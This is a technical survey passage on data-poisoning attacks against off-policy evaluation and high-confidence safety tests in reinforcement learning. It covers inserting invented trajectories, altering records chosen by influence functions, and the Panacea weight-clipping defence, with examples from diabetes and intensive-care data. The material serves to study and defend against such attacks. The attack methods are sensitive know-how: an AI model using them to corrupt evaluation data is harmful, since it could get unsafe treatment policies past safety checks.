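| J(πb) | 0.797 | 0.218 |
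| J(πe) | 0.728 | 0.145 |
| False trajectories needed with WIS | 1 | 1 |
| False trajectories needed with IS | 49 | 49 |

The worse policy passed in about 0 per cent of trials when there were fewer false trajectories than the number in the table, and in about 100 per cent from that number on. Ozisik (2021) reports the same figures in *Concentration Inequalities in the Wild*, a dissertation partly about such inequalities when their assumptions fail. The diabetes result is more alarming because the accepted policy's expected return was a third lower than that of the policy it would replace. Ozisik and Thomas ran the same tests with Panacea, a defence that clips the weights, which usually raised the number of false trajectories needed.

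The WIS result follows from the size of i*. Genuine weights have an expected value of 1, so 1,500 of them add up to roughly 1,500. In the diabetes problem, the WIS estimate starts near 0.145 and has to reach about 0.25, which is J(πb) plus the slack of 0.0316. One false trajectory with a weight of about 210 raises it that far. In the grid-world, the estimate has to rise from 0.728 to about 0.829, which takes a weight of about 880. Any larger weight also works, and i* exceeded the required weight in both problems.

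The attack is much harder when the weights are smaller. In the two-meal clinic, where i* is only 9, if the 1,500 genuine days fall exactly in the expected proportions, the attacker would need 42 false days to get the worse rule past a WIS test and 66 for an IS test. So a WIS test fails after one false record only when πe and πb differ enough, or the trajectories are long enough, for one weight to be comparable to the sum of all the others.

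### Why 49 appears twice

The two problems have little in common, yet the IS test failed at the same number in both. The paper does not explain this, but a short calculation (not one of theirs) does. After the attack, the IS bound equals

nA/(n + k) + i*(k/(n + k) − √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k))).

When i* is very large, the genuine data in the first term hardly matter, and neither does J(πb), which is below 1. The outcome depends on whether the expression multiplied by i* is positive. It is positive when

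k > √((n + k) ln(1/δ)/2).

For n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the two sides are equal at k = 48.2, so 49 is the first whole number that works. Ozisik and Thomas mention 0.05 and 0.01 as typical values of δ. A δ of 0.01 would have given 60, so the experiment very probably used 0.05.

The calculation also explains the abrupt change. The expression is −0.0001 at k = 48 and +0.0005 at k = 49. If i* is about 1,900 or more, this increase moves the bound from below J(πb) to above it, whatever the two policies' true returns. When those returns are closer together, a smaller i* is enough, about 145 in the diabetes problem and about 170 in the grid-world.

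The threshold grows with the square root of the number of records, so the fraction of false records that the test tolerates shrinks roughly as 1/√n:

| Genuine trajectories | False trajectories needed | Share of the file |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 16 | 9.6% |
| 1,500 | 49 | 3.2% |
| 15,000 | 151 | 1.0% |
| 150,000 | 475 | 0.3% |

A larger file is harder to attack if the attacker can insert only a fixed number of records, but it is more vulnerable if the error rate is constant. If 1 per cent of the records were as damaging as the attacker's, the IS test would still work at 1,500 trajectories but fail at about 15,000.

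The Maurer–Pontil bound without clipping is tighter but tolerates even fewer false trajectories. The same calculation, again with a very large i*, gives 21 for 1,500 genuine ones. This number stays at about 22 however much genuine data the clinic collects, because the part of the slack that depends on the range shrinks as 1/n. A single extreme record may lower this bound, since it raises the measured variance as well as the average, but a couple of dozen copies are enough to raise it.

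### What the resistance of IS is worth

The scale of the published charts suggests that the IS test is not robust, even though it survives 48 of the worst possible records. The vertical axis of the IS chart runs from −10²⁹ to 3 × 10²⁹ for the grid-world and from −200 to 100 for diabetes, although the quantity being bounded lies between 0 and 1 in both. By the formula above, the undefended bound at k = 150 is about 0.061 times i*. If the grid-world line ends near the top of its chart, i* is about 5 × 10³⁰ and the bound on clean data is around −1.6 × 10²⁹. The same reasoning for diabetes gives an i* of about 1,600 and a clean bound of around −50.

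On clean data, these tests therefore reject the worse policy because the slack is far larger than any possible return, and they would almost certainly reject an excellent policy too. The attacker's first 48 trajectories only use up this slack. In the grid-world, the bound then goes from about −5 × 10²⁶ at k = 48 to about 3 × 10²⁷ at k = 49, without ever taking a value that could be an expected return.

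The WIS bound is informative by comparison. With a slack of 0.0316, it starts at about 0.70 in the grid-world and 0.11 in the diabetes problem, close to the true values of 0.728 and 0.145. It rejects both policies because they are worse than the behavior policy, and it could accept a policy that was clearly better. But the gap to J(πb) is only about 0.1, so one trajectory with a large importance weight closes it.

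Ozisik and Thomas warn that the experiment does not show that IS is less sensitive than WIS. They attribute the early failure of WIS to its accuracy, since a small change in an accurate estimate is enough to reverse the conclusion. They also warn that the formulas do not show that WIS is safer, even though the possible rise is far smaller for WIS than for IS. The outcome also depends on how far apart the two policies are and how close the clean bound is to the truth. An IS test with a bound of −10²⁹ is hard to fool because it rejects almost any new policy, which also makes it almost useless.

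### Could the clinic notice?

A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper thought invented trajectories might be recognisable, and suggested that a model fitted to the data might single out the few that contradict the rest. Extreme weights can also be checked without a model. Because weights under πb have an expected value of 1, a genuine trajectory has a weight of x or more with probability at most 1/x. If a file of 1,500 trajectories contains a weight of 5 × 10³⁰, the clinic can be practically certain that the record did not come from πb.

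This check would detect the attack on IS. To bring the bound above zero, the false records must raise the average weighted return above the slack, which raises the average weight by at least as much. In the diabetes problem, the average weight would be about 50 instead of 1. Genuine data would produce an average that high at most 2 per cent of the time. The clinic could then refuse to approve anything until someone had looked at the file.

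The attack on WIS is harder to detect. In the grid-world, an attacker who expected the check could use a weight of 900 instead of the maximum. A single trajectory with a weight that large would not necessarily look suspicious among 1,500 genuine ones. Genuine trajectories with such large weights are rare, but they carry much of the information about πe.

Another reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas objected that the attack is a stand-in for real errors, and that it is hard to know how much worse the attack is. Ozisik and Thomas compare the 49 trajectories to their example of the misconfigured insulin pump, or to severe weather that disables a self-driving car's sensors. Neither fault would normally produce 49 copies of the most damaging record. If the pump logged 49 perfect days in the diabetes problem, but with ordinary weights of about 1, the WIS estimate would rise from 0.145 to 0.172, and the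 bound would stay well below the 0.218 needed to pass.

Mistakes in the recorded action are more dangerous than this example suggests. A mistyped dose is often one that πb would hardly ever give, so the denominator of the weight is tiny. If πe favours that dose, the faulty record outweighs hundreds of correct ones. A record like the attacker's could therefore arise by accident, though this may be unlikely, and a single such record is enough to distort the WIS estimate.

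The analysis also leaves out some attacks, such as changes to existing records. Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, found that even small changes of this kind can cause large errors in many estimates. The reviewer who suggested fitting a model found it odd that Ozisik and Thomas ignore attacks on the choice of πe. They reply in the paper that such attacks could make bad candidates more frequent but would not change the definition of α-security, which already assumes a bad candidate. However, the size of α depends on the candidate through i*. When the clinic takes its search and test data from the same file, an attacker who can add to one can probably add to the other. The attacker could first steer the search towards a policy that often chooses actions πb almost never takes, which would make a single false trajectory more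 likely to get that policy through the test.

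## Panacea: clipping chosen to limit an attacker

A false trajectory raises the lower bound mostly through its importance weight, so Ozisik and Thomas protect the safety test by clipping large weights. Their algorithm, Panacea, chooses a clipping threshold that prevents k false trajectories from raising the bound by more than α, whereas the 2015 method chooses the threshold that gives the highest bound.

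The user supplies k and α along with the ordinary test's inputs. Panacea first computes the threshold c from these numbers. It then calculates each trajectory's weight and replaces any weight above c with c. It applies this rule to every trajectory, without checking which are false. Finally, it runs the usual test on the clipped data. The threshold does not depend on the logged returns, so the proof that clipping keeps an IS lower bound valid still applies.

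### The threshold for importance sampling

Let s(n) again stand for √(ln(1/δ)/2n). Without clipping, k false trajectories can raise the IS bound by at most i*(s(n) − s(n + k) + k/(n + k)), where i* is the largest possible weight. After clipping, no weight exceeds c, so c replaces i* both in the false trajectories and in the slack. Setting the largest rise equal to α and solving for c gives

c = α / (s(n) − s(n + k) + k/(n + k)).

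For 1,500 genuine trajectories, k = 50 and δ = 0.05, the two square roots differ by 0.0005 and the last term is 0.0323. With α = 0.1, c is therefore 0.1/0.0328, or about 3.05. Because the last term is much larger than the difference between the square roots, c is roughly α divided by the fraction of trajectories in the file that are false. Doubling the number of both genuine and false trajectories barely changes c.

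In the two-meal clinic, the days have weights of 0.25, 1.5 and 9, so a threshold of 3.05 affects only the days with two high doses. The table assumes that the 1,500 genuine days fall exactly in the expected proportions and that the attacker adds 50 days, each with two high doses and a return of 1.

| Margin α | Threshold c | Bound on genuine data | Bound after the attack | Largest rise the formula allows |
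|---|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | – | 0.156 | 0.436 | 0.295 |
| 0.1 | 3.05 | 0.296 | 0.383 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.305 | 0.131 | 0.137 | 0.01 |

With α = 0.1, clipping also tightens the bound on genuine data. It lowers the estimate from 0.44 to 0.39 but reduces the slack from 0.28 to 0.10. If the clinic had set α above 0.295, c would have been above 9 and Panacea would have changed nothing.

With α = 0.01, c falls to about 0.3. Genuine weights average 1, so a threshold this low affects ordinary trajectories. Panacea cuts the weight of days with one high dose from 1.5 to about 0.3. These days and the days with two high doses make up 36 per cent of the file. No weighted return can exceed 0.305, so the bound would stay below 0.305 even if every patient had a perfect day. J(πb) is 0.52, so the test would reject every new rule.

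A reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked what happens if the attacker knows that the clinic uses Panacea. They answered that the best attack stays the same, because the clipped bound still never falls when a false trajectory's weight or return goes up. But any weight of c or more now has the same effect, so the attacker doesn't need an extreme one. With c = 3.05, a weight of 3.05 is enough, and up to a third of genuine trajectories could have weights that high. Looking for extreme weights would therefore no longer expose the attack, although the attack would also do less harm.

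The IS threshold does not depend on the two policies. A ten-meal clinic, where i* is 59,049, would get the same c of 3.05 and the same limit of 0.1 on the rise in its bound. Without clipping, 50 false days could raise that bound by more than 1,900.

### The threshold for weighted importance sampling

For WIS, the same substitution gives a largest rise of

s(n) − s(n + k) + kc/(imin + kc),

where imin is the smallest possible weight. Writing d for s(n) − s(n + k), setting this rise equal to α and solving for c gives

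c = imin(α − d) / (k(1 − α + d)).

In the two-meal clinic, imin is 0.25. With k = 50 and α = 0.1, c is 0.00055, far below the smallest weight in the file, so Panacea replaces every weight with c. WIS divides by the sum of the weights, so c cancels and the estimate is the plain average of the logged returns. On genuine data, this average estimates J(πb), about 0.52, whatever new rule the clinic is considering.

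Although the paper does not mention it, algebra shows that the formula puts c below imin whenever α is at most k/(k + 1). Even for a single false trajectory, this covers every α up to 0.5. For such values, the test subtracts the slack from the old policy's average return and compares the result with the old policy's expected return. On genuine data, it will therefore almost always reject the new policy, however good it is. If πe never takes some action that πb takes, imin is 0, so the formula sets c to 0, every weight becomes 0, and the WIS estimate is undefined.

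The formula is so strict because it allows for the genuine weights adding up to only imin, which is very pessimistic for 1,500 trajectories whose weights average 1.

The proof also has an error for small α. Suppose every genuine return is 0 and every false one is 1. After clipping, the false trajectories have weights of c and no genuine weight is larger, so the false ones receive at least k/(n + k) of the total weight. For k = 50 this minimum is 0.032, whatever the value of c. Yet the formula gives a threshold for α = 0.01, which is meant to keep the bound from rising by more than 0.01. The proof assumes that the genuine weights still add up to at least imin after clipping, but at this threshold they add up to only 0.29 times imin. The IS formula avoids this problem because IS divides by the number of trajectories.

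### The experiments

Ozisik and Thomas tested Panacea on the grid-world and diabetes problems they had used for the undefended tests, again with 1,500 genuine trajectories and up to 150 false ones. They gave Panacea the true k each time. The table shows how many false trajectories it took for the worse policy to pass. "None" means 150 were not enough.

| Estimator | Margin α | Diabetes | Grid-world |
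|---|---|---|---|
| IS | no clipping | 49 | 49 |
| IS | 5 | 49 | 50 |
| IS | 1 | 53 | 55 |
| IS | 0.5 | 59 | 68 |
| IS | 0.1 | none | none |
| WIS | no clipping | 1 | 1 |
| WIS | 1 | 1 | none |
| WIS | 0.5 | 65 | none |
| WIS | 0.01 | 65 | none |

*Security Analysis of Safe & Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a conference poster by Ozisik and Thomas, reverses the paper's order of the two IS figures for α = 0.5. The paper's order must be right, because at k = 59 the bound in the grid-world could reach only about 0.79, and it needed 0.797.

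The IS test with α = 0.5 fails at only a slightly larger k than the undefended test. From k = 49 on, the false trajectories still add more to the bound than the slack subtracts, because c multiplies both amounts. Clipping only reduces the size of their effect after that. In the diabetes problem with k = 59 and α = 0.5, c is 13, so the false trajectories add 0.49 to the bound and the slack subtracts 0.40. The net gain of 0.09 is enough to raise the bound for the worse policy, whose expected return is 0.145, to the required 0.218.

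With α = 0.1, the net gain is too small for the attack to succeed. At k = 150, c is 1.08 and the slack on genuine data is 0.034, so the bound on genuine data in the diabetes problem is at most about 0.111. The attack can raise it by at most 0.1, to 0.211, just below 0.218. This case is the paper's best evidence for Panacea, because the IS formula is sound and the attack failed.

Panacea appears to help WIS even more, raising resistance in the diabetes problem from one false trajectory to 65. The number is the same for α = 0.01 and α = 0.5, although 0.01 is a far stricter threshold, as one would expect if Panacea had made all the weights equal in both cases. The bound would then be the average of all the logged returns, genuine and false, minus the slack. With genuine returns averaging 0.218, it would reach J(πb) at 62 false trajectories, and with an average of 0.2165, at exactly 65. The same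 calculation for the grid-world gives about 250, well above the 150 that Ozisik and Thomas tried.

So the WIS test resisted the attack because its result no longer depended on the new policy's return. A policy with twice the expected return would have received the same bound and been rejected too. Ozisik and Thomas acknowledge that lower clipping thresholds make the algorithm keep the old policy more often, but they did not test whether Panacea would accept a better policy. In both of their problems, the new policy is worse than the old one.

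Panacea's failure in the diabetes domain with one false trajectory and α = 1 also follows from the formula. For k = 1, c is about 95,000 times imin, so a false trajectory can keep a very large weight. In the grid-world, imin is presumably so small that a weight 95,000 times as large is still tiny.

### Which level the bound must reach

The formal guarantee concerns a test in which the bound must reach J(πb) + α, but in the experiments Ozisik and Thomas compared the bound with J(πb). The IS failures in the table therefore do not contradict the guarantee. In each case, the bound on genuine data was below J(πb) and Panacea kept the rise within α, so the attacked bound could not have reached J(πb) + α.

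A clinic that wants the full guarantee has to raise the required level. In the diabetes problem with α = 0.1, the new policy's bound would have to reach 0.318 instead of 0.218. With k = 50 the slack adds 0.096, so the estimate would have to be about 0.41, nearly twice the old policy's expected return. With α = 0.5 the required level is 0.718, which few dosing rules are likely to meet.

If the clinic leaves the level at J(πb), it has only the weaker guarantee, in which α is the loss it is prepared to accept. The worse policy in the diabetes problem had an expected return 0.073 below the old policy's, so accepting it at k = 59 was within the guarantee with α = 0.5 and would have been with α = 0.1 too. With α = 0.1, the test rejected it because of the slack and the clipping, but a policy only slightly worse than the old one might have passed. The clinic would need an α below 0.073 for the guarantee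 alone to rule out the worse policy.

For WIS, even raising the level may not be enough. With α = 0.01, the required level in the diabetes problem is 0.228. If all the weights are equal, the bound reaches that level at about 85 false trajectories, which is within the range Ozisik and Thomas tested.

### Objections and replies

All four reviewers supported acceptance, but one doubted whether Panacea would be practical because the user has to give an upper limit on the number of false records. How realistic this is, and how tight the limit can be, varies greatly between fields. Ozisik and Thomas suggest using known error rates for the programs that process the data, such as those that extract information from text or images. This works best when the program has already been checked on similar records, but nobody has an error rate for a deliberate intruder. The limit also has to be higher than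 the average number of errors, to allow for chance. If a program gets 2 per cent of 1,550 records wrong on average, the clinic should expect 31 errors but would need to set the limit, k, at about 40.

With IS, the effect of a wrong k is predictable. Suppose the clinic states 25 when the file contains 50 false trajectories. With α = 0.1, Panacea sets c to 6.0 instead of 3.05, and the bound can rise by 0.197, about twice α. If the clinic cautiously states 100, c falls to 1.6 and the guarantee holds, but Panacea clips many more genuine trajectories. The experiments always used the true k, so they do not show how Panacea performs with a realistic guess.

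Another reviewer suspected that an α of 1 or more, which some of the experiments used, was pointless when returns lie between 0 and 1. Such an α adds no guarantee, since no policy can be more than 1 worse than the old one, but the experiments with larger values do show how protection fades as α grows. Ozisik and Thomas agree that α is meaningful only between 0 and 1, and only if it is below the rise that would be possible without clipping. They recommend choosing α based on how far apart good and bad policies usually are in the field. By that standard, 0.5 is far too large for the diabetes problem.

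With IS, Panacea also weakens attacks on the choice of πe, which the same reviewer had missed in the analysis. After clipping, the largest rise is α for every πe, so an attacker gains nothing by steering the search towards a candidate with a very large i*. The attacker can still fill the search with bad candidates, and a clinic that repeats the procedure often enough will accept one by chance.

A third reviewer objected that the attack is meant to represent real faults but doesn't resemble them, making it hard to judge whether the algorithm is worth the effort. Ozisik repeats in her later research statement that an algorithm robust to an attacker is also robust to ordinary anomalies. That is true of anomalies the attacker could produce, but it doesn't address the drawbacks of the extra protection. Suppose a faulty pump adds 50 perfect days with ordinary weights of about 1. With c = 3.05,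 these days can raise the IS bound by about 0.034, a third of the 0.1 that the clinic has allowed for. If the clinic knew that all its faults were of this kind, it could keep the same threshold and raise the required level by much less. But it seldom knows this, and a mistyped dose can produce a large weight.

The reviewers also asked about safe learning methods that have no safety test, such as algorithms that build a model of the environment and search only among policies that can be expected to match the old one. One reviewer guessed that these would not be robust at all and that a counterexample would be easy to construct. Ozisik and Thomas replied that their definition of security could be applied to such methods, but they did not analyze any. Panacea would be of little use for these methods because it clips importance weights, which they do not use.

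The third reviewer thought the work might be too specialised for the conference, but raised the score after Ozisik and Thomas promised to explain the context more fully. The meta-reviewer recommended acceptance and asked them to make the scope clearer. The meta-reviewer also suggested a warning that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's own safety requirements, which the published paper includes, using diabetes treatment as the example.

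No later work appears to extend Panacea or test it independently, although some papers that cite it may do so. Ozisik repeats the algorithm, proofs and results in her 2021 dissertation without new experiments. The plans in her research statement include robust statistics and the analysis of worst or average cases, but no new version of Panacea.

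## Altering existing records: the attacks of 2022

Ozisik and Thomas's attacker adds invented trajectories to the data. In 2022, Lobo and colleagues studied an attacker who instead makes limited changes to a small share of the genuine records. This attacker knows the data, the evaluation policy and the analyst's estimation method. Lobo and colleagues consider such knowledge realistic in healthcare, where researchers often publish their models so that others can check them. The attacker may want to make a bad policy look good or a good one look bad.

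This attacker alters individual transitions rather than whole trajectories. A transition is one step, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The choice of unit affects the share of records counted as false. If trajectories have 50 steps and someone changes 5 per cent of all transitions at random, about 92 per cent of the trajectories will contain at least one change.

### Ranking records by influence

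An attacker who can change only a limited number of transitions has to find the ones that affect the estimate most. Trying every possible selection would take far too long, so Lobo and colleagues use influence functions, a statistical tool that measures how strongly an estimate depends on a single record.

In the simplest version, a record's influence is the amount by which the estimate changes when the analyst deletes that record. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, derived exact formulas for several estimators. Deleting trajectory i, with weight wᵢ and return gᵢ, changes the IS estimate by

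(IS − wᵢgᵢ)/(n − 1)

and the WIS estimate by

wᵢ(WIS − gᵢ)/(W − wᵢ),

where W is the sum of all the weights. For the day with two high doses in the clinic's 25-day sample, the first formula gives −0.057 and the second +0.135, matching the fall in IS and the rise in WIS described earlier. Gottesman and colleagues saw a similar dependence on the estimator in simulated cancer treatment, where IS, WIS and a third estimator each had a different set of five most influential trajectories.

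Lobo and colleagues need the effect of a small change instead of a deletion. Let v be the estimate, xᵢ the state in transition i, and θ the parameters that the analyst fits to the data. The influence of xᵢ is then

∂v/∂xᵢ + (∂v/∂θ)(∂θ/∂xᵢ).

The first term is the direct effect of changing the state while the fitted parameters stay the same. The second is the indirect effect, which arises because the analyst will fit the parameters to the altered file. The attacker can calculate it from the curvature of the fitting error, without refitting the parameters for each record.

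Changing a transition shifts the estimate by approximately the transition's influence multiplied by the size of the change, and the effects of different transitions add up. The attacker therefore picks the transitions with the largest influence and moves each one as far as the limit allows in the harmful direction. Under the limit used in the experiments, the attacker does the most damage by putting the entire change into one measurement, such as a laboratory value.

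The method is approximate and may miss more damaging changes, so an estimator that shows only a small error may still be vulnerable. A large error does prove that an estimator is vulnerable. By contrast, Ozisik and Thomas could prove which trajectory was the most damaging to add.

### Five estimators and their weak points

In earlier sections, the clinic knew the action probabilities under πb. Lobo and colleagues assume that the analyst must estimate them from the logged states and actions, using logistic regression (a standard method for predicting which of several options someone will choose). Altered states can distort these estimates and so change the weights even of trajectories that the attacker did not alter.

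Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) is a direct method, which fits a value function q(s, a) without using weights. This function gives the expected return after taking action a in state s and following πe from then on. The value at one step should equal the reward plus the discounted value at the next step, so BRM chooses the function that best satisfies this rule across the logged data. It then averages the function over the starting states to estimate the return of πe. An attacker can move the estimate by distorting the fitted function, and an error at a late step carries back to earlier steps.

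WIS and per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) are both open to attack through the estimated behaviour policy. PDIS multiplies each reward by the action ratios up to that step only, since later actions cannot affect an earlier reward, and divides the total by the number of trajectories. Its consistent weighted form, CPDIS, also depends on the estimated behaviour policy, but divides at each step by the sum of the weights up to that step.

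The weighted doubly robust estimator (WDR) starts from a fitted value function and uses normalised weights to correct its errors. It is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is accurate if either the value function or the behaviour policy is right. This helps little here, because the analyst fits both to the same corrupted file.

An altered state can also change the probability that πe gives to the logged action. The evaluation policies in these experiments were deterministic. If πe would have acted differently in the altered state, the ratio for that step falls to almost zero, and so does the weight of the whole trajectory.

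### The experiments

Lobo and colleagues tested the attack on five simulated problems. In Cancer, a policy decides each month whether to give chemotherapy, and in HIV it chooses among four treatments. Mountain Car is the task described earlier. In Cartpole, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. In Gridworld, a program moves from one corner of a continuous area towards another, and one of its two moves has a 5 per cent chance of sending it back to the start.

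The behaviour policy copied the evaluation policy, except that it chose a random action 5 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent in HIV. Lobo and colleagues kept the two policies this close to make the attack difficult. The attacker changed only the states, although the method could also change rewards. The table gives the error as a percentage of the original estimate. Each range is a 95 per cent interval for the average of the middle half of ten runs.

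| Problem | Direction of attack | BRM | WIS | PDIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | up | 0.9–1.0 | 0.7 | 9.0–10.7 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV | down | 343–441 | 0–0.1 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | down | 95–98 | 0.0 | 97–98 | 0.0 | 26–27 |
| Cartpole | up | 0.0 | 0.02–0.05 | 4 × 10⁹ – 4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mountain Car | up | 0.05–0.07 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | 0.02–0.03 |

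The attacker most likely changed 5 per cent of the transitions to produce these errors, but the exact share is unclear. In their introduction, Lobo and colleagues report errors above 340 per cent in HIV and 100 per cent in Mountain Car from changing 3 to 5 per cent of the states, and those numbers match the table. A separate HIV experiment with a share of 0.05 gave an error of 334 per cent for BRM, also close to the table. However, they label the table with a share of 1.0. Elsewhere they write 0.05 for 5 per cent, so 1.0 would mean every transition, but it could also mean 1 per cent. They also write that changing "only 0.05%" of the data is enough, which is probably a slip for 5 per cent.

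Calling the changes "small" also understates them. The limit was half of σ, where σ is roughly the typical distance between two states picked at random from the file. That distance adds up the differences in all the measurements, but the attacker can apply the whole change to one. A state in HIV has six measurements. If they were independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the attacker could move one of them by about 3.5 standard deviations. A doctor might well notice such a value, at least in a patient whose other readings were ordinary.

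Two standard outlier detectors, Isolation Forest and Local Outlier Factor, were of limited use against these changes. When Lobo and colleagues attacked WDR, Isolation Forest found every altered transition in Cancer, but it also flagged 26 per cent of the genuine ones. That is about five genuine transitions for each altered one. In HIV it found 47 per cent of the altered transitions. Local Outlier Factor never found more than 8 per cent of the altered transitions.

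### What the errors mean

The headline figure of 340 per cent comes from an attack that lowered the estimate, making a good policy look bad. Ozisik and Thomas set aside this kind of error. Percentages can also mislead when the original estimate is close to zero, because even a modest change is then a large percentage of it.

The largest errors would also be the easiest to notice. In the usual version of Cartpole, the program gets a reward of 1 for each step, so a run of 100 steps cannot return more than 100, and an estimate tens of millions of times too high is impossible. In Cancer, the attack raised the PDIS estimate by only 9 to 11 per cent, but this is more worrying for a safety test because the estimate went up and may still have looked plausible.

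Lobo and colleagues compared their attack with three simpler ones to test whether choosing the changes carefully mattered. Random changes to random transitions caused hardly any error. The same was true of a method adapted from attacks on image classifiers, which makes the fitted model worse without targeting the policy's estimated return. The third attack picked transitions at random but moved each in the most harmful direction. In Cancer and HIV, it did almost as much damage as the full attack, perhaps because all the transitions there had similar influence.

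The direction of the changes therefore mattered more in those two problems than which transitions the attacker chose. This is fairly reassuring for a sensor with random errors, but less so for one that has drifted, because drift moves every reading the same way, and that direction could be harmful.

### Why WIS resisted this attack and not the earlier one

WIS estimates barely moved in four of the five problems, yet in 2020 a single invented trajectory was enough to defeat a WIS safety test. The two attackers differ in what they can control. Ozisik and Thomas's 2020 attacker chooses both the weight and the return of the false trajectory, so it can pull the estimate towards 1.

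In the 2022 experiments, the attacker could not change any reward, so WIS remained a weighted average of genuine returns. The two policies also agreed on most actions, so those returns were probably similar, and shifting weight between trajectories had little effect. Lobo and colleagues suggest that normalising the weights reduces the importance of any single record, especially when rewards are spread evenly along the trajectory, but this holds only if no single weight dominates the sum.

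Returns in the clinic's 25-day sample range from 0.2 to 0.6, so an attacker who can change only the weights cannot raise WIS above 0.6. An attacker who can add an invented day with a return of 1 and a weight of 900 could raise it to 0.985. However, the old rule's expected return is 0.52, so even the weaker attacker could get the worse rule accepted by shifting enough weight to the days with higher returns.

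The two studies also define failure differently. Ozisik and Thomas count how many false trajectories it takes for a bad policy to pass the test, while Lobo and colleagues measure how far the estimate moves. Even a change as small as the 0.7 per cent in the table could alter the result of a test if the estimate is close to the threshold.

WIS did fail in Mountain Car, with an error of 100 per cent, and Lobo and colleagues do not explain why. In the standard version of this task every step has a reward of −1, so all returns are negative and no weighted average of them can be zero. Yet an upward error of exactly 100 per cent means the estimate became zero. The altered states may have made almost every weight vanish. With 150 steps per trajectory, changing 5 per cent of the transitions means seven or eight changes in an average trajectory, and a single near-zero ratio is enough to make that trajectory's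 weight vanish. If so, the analyst could have noticed, because genuine weights average about 1.

### Why a floor on the probabilities did not help

Following common practice, Lobo and colleagues raised any estimated behaviour probability below 0.01 to 0.01, which limits the ratio for one step to 100.

But this does not limit the product of the ratios. Two steps at the floor can give a weight of 10,000, and four can give 100 million. Even above the floor, if the attacker halves the estimated probability at each of 20 steps, say from 0.9 to 0.45, the trajectory's weight grows about a millionfold. PDIS has no normalisation to offset this, which probably explains its enormous error in Cartpole.

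The 2015 method and Panacea clip the product of the ratios, or the weighted return, which prevents many moderate changes from combining into an unlimited weight. A clinic can also reduce the problem by recording the probability of each dose when the policy chooses it. Altered states would then no longer affect the denominator of the weight, but they could still affect the numerator.

### Consequences for lower bounds

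Lobo and colleagues measured point estimates. They did not compute confidence bounds or run a safety test, so we cannot tell from their results how often a worse policy would pass such a test. But a lower bound starts from an estimate, and the margin subtracted from it allows only for chance, not for corrupted data.

With the Hoeffding formula, any rise in a WIS estimate raises the bound by the same amount. If the attack in Cancer raised a WIS estimate of 0.5 by 0.7 per cent, the bound would rise by 0.0035. That is about a ninth of the slack with 1,500 trajectories, but more than the slack with 150,000.

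The effect on bounds that use the measured variance is harder to predict. Inflating a few weights enormously raises the variance along with the average, as adding an extreme invented record does. But if the attacker raises many weights slightly, the average can rise with little extra variance.

Panacea can in principle cover altered records, but the user has to count every trajectory that contains a change as corrupted. With 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps, 5 per cent of the transitions altered, and a margin α of 0.1, the IS threshold c is about 2 if all the changes fall within 50 trajectories. If the changes are spread at random, they affect about 920 trajectories, and c is about 0.1. No IS bound could then exceed 0.1, and the test would reject almost any policy.

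### What a clinician found in real records

Gottesman and colleagues developed their influence formulas to help people find unreliable estimates. They tested them on data from intensive-care patients with acute hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. The evaluation data contained 6,863 transitions from 346 patient stays. The new policy recommended the treatment doctors had given most often in the 50 most similar states. A direct method estimated the policy's return by averaging over similar recorded transitions.

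The researchers flagged every transition whose deletion would change the estimate by more than 5 per cent, and an intensive-care doctor reviewed the six they found. One, with an influence of 29 per cent, showed a sharp, untreated fall in blood pressure. The patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, so the doctor concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief episode of no clinical importance. When the researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal reading, the transition no longer had a high influence.

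In another transition, the patient's consciousness and blood pressure worsened suddenly, but the record showed no treatment until the next step. The doctor attributed this to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, this transition was no longer influential either. Gottesman and colleagues published charts of the other four transitions but did not report what the doctor concluded about them.

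This is a small study with one doctor, but it confirms that ordinary clerical and measurement errors can strongly affect a real evaluation. A genuine record can also have high influence, as the clinic's day with two high doses does, at 31 per cent on WIS. Gottesman and colleagues therefore leave an expert to judge whether an influential record is false, and they warn that an estimate with no influential records may still be wrong for other reasons.

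Correcting records by hand can also bias the lower bound. If the reviewer corrects only the records that make the new policy look bad, the bound will rise even when the policy is no better. To prevent this, the clinic would need to set the review rules in advance and keep the reviewer from knowing whether each correction would raise or lower the bound.

Such a review would probably expose the invented trajectory of 2020. In the diabetes problem, a false trajectory had raised WIS from 0.145 to 0.25, so deleting it would change the estimate by 42 per cent. The 2022 attack would be much harder to find this way. The HIV file had 50,000 transitions, so altering 5 per cent of them changes 2,500. An error of 340 per cent is then an average of about 0.14 per cent for each altered transition, far below the 5 per cent threshold at which Gottesman and colleagues asked a doctor to look.

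## Limits and certificates for policies learned from corrupted data, 2021–2023

The work described so far concerns whether false records could get an already proposed policy through a test. From 2021, several groups studied the broader question of how good a policy an algorithm can guarantee when it learns from a file in which a fraction ε of the records is false. This also matters to a clinic that runs a safety test, because its candidate policies usually come from the same file as its test data.

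The measure of success here is instead the error, defined as the gap between the expected return of the best policy and that of the learned one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count false transitions rather than false trajectories. Their attacker reads the whole dataset and then replaces any fraction ε of the transitions.

### Why the error grows with the size of the problem

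Zhang and colleagues study linear problems, in which d numbers, called features, describe each state–action pair. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the next-state probabilities have a similar form. A plain table is a special case with one feature for each pair. With H steps per episode, no method can guarantee an error below the order of dHε for every such problem.

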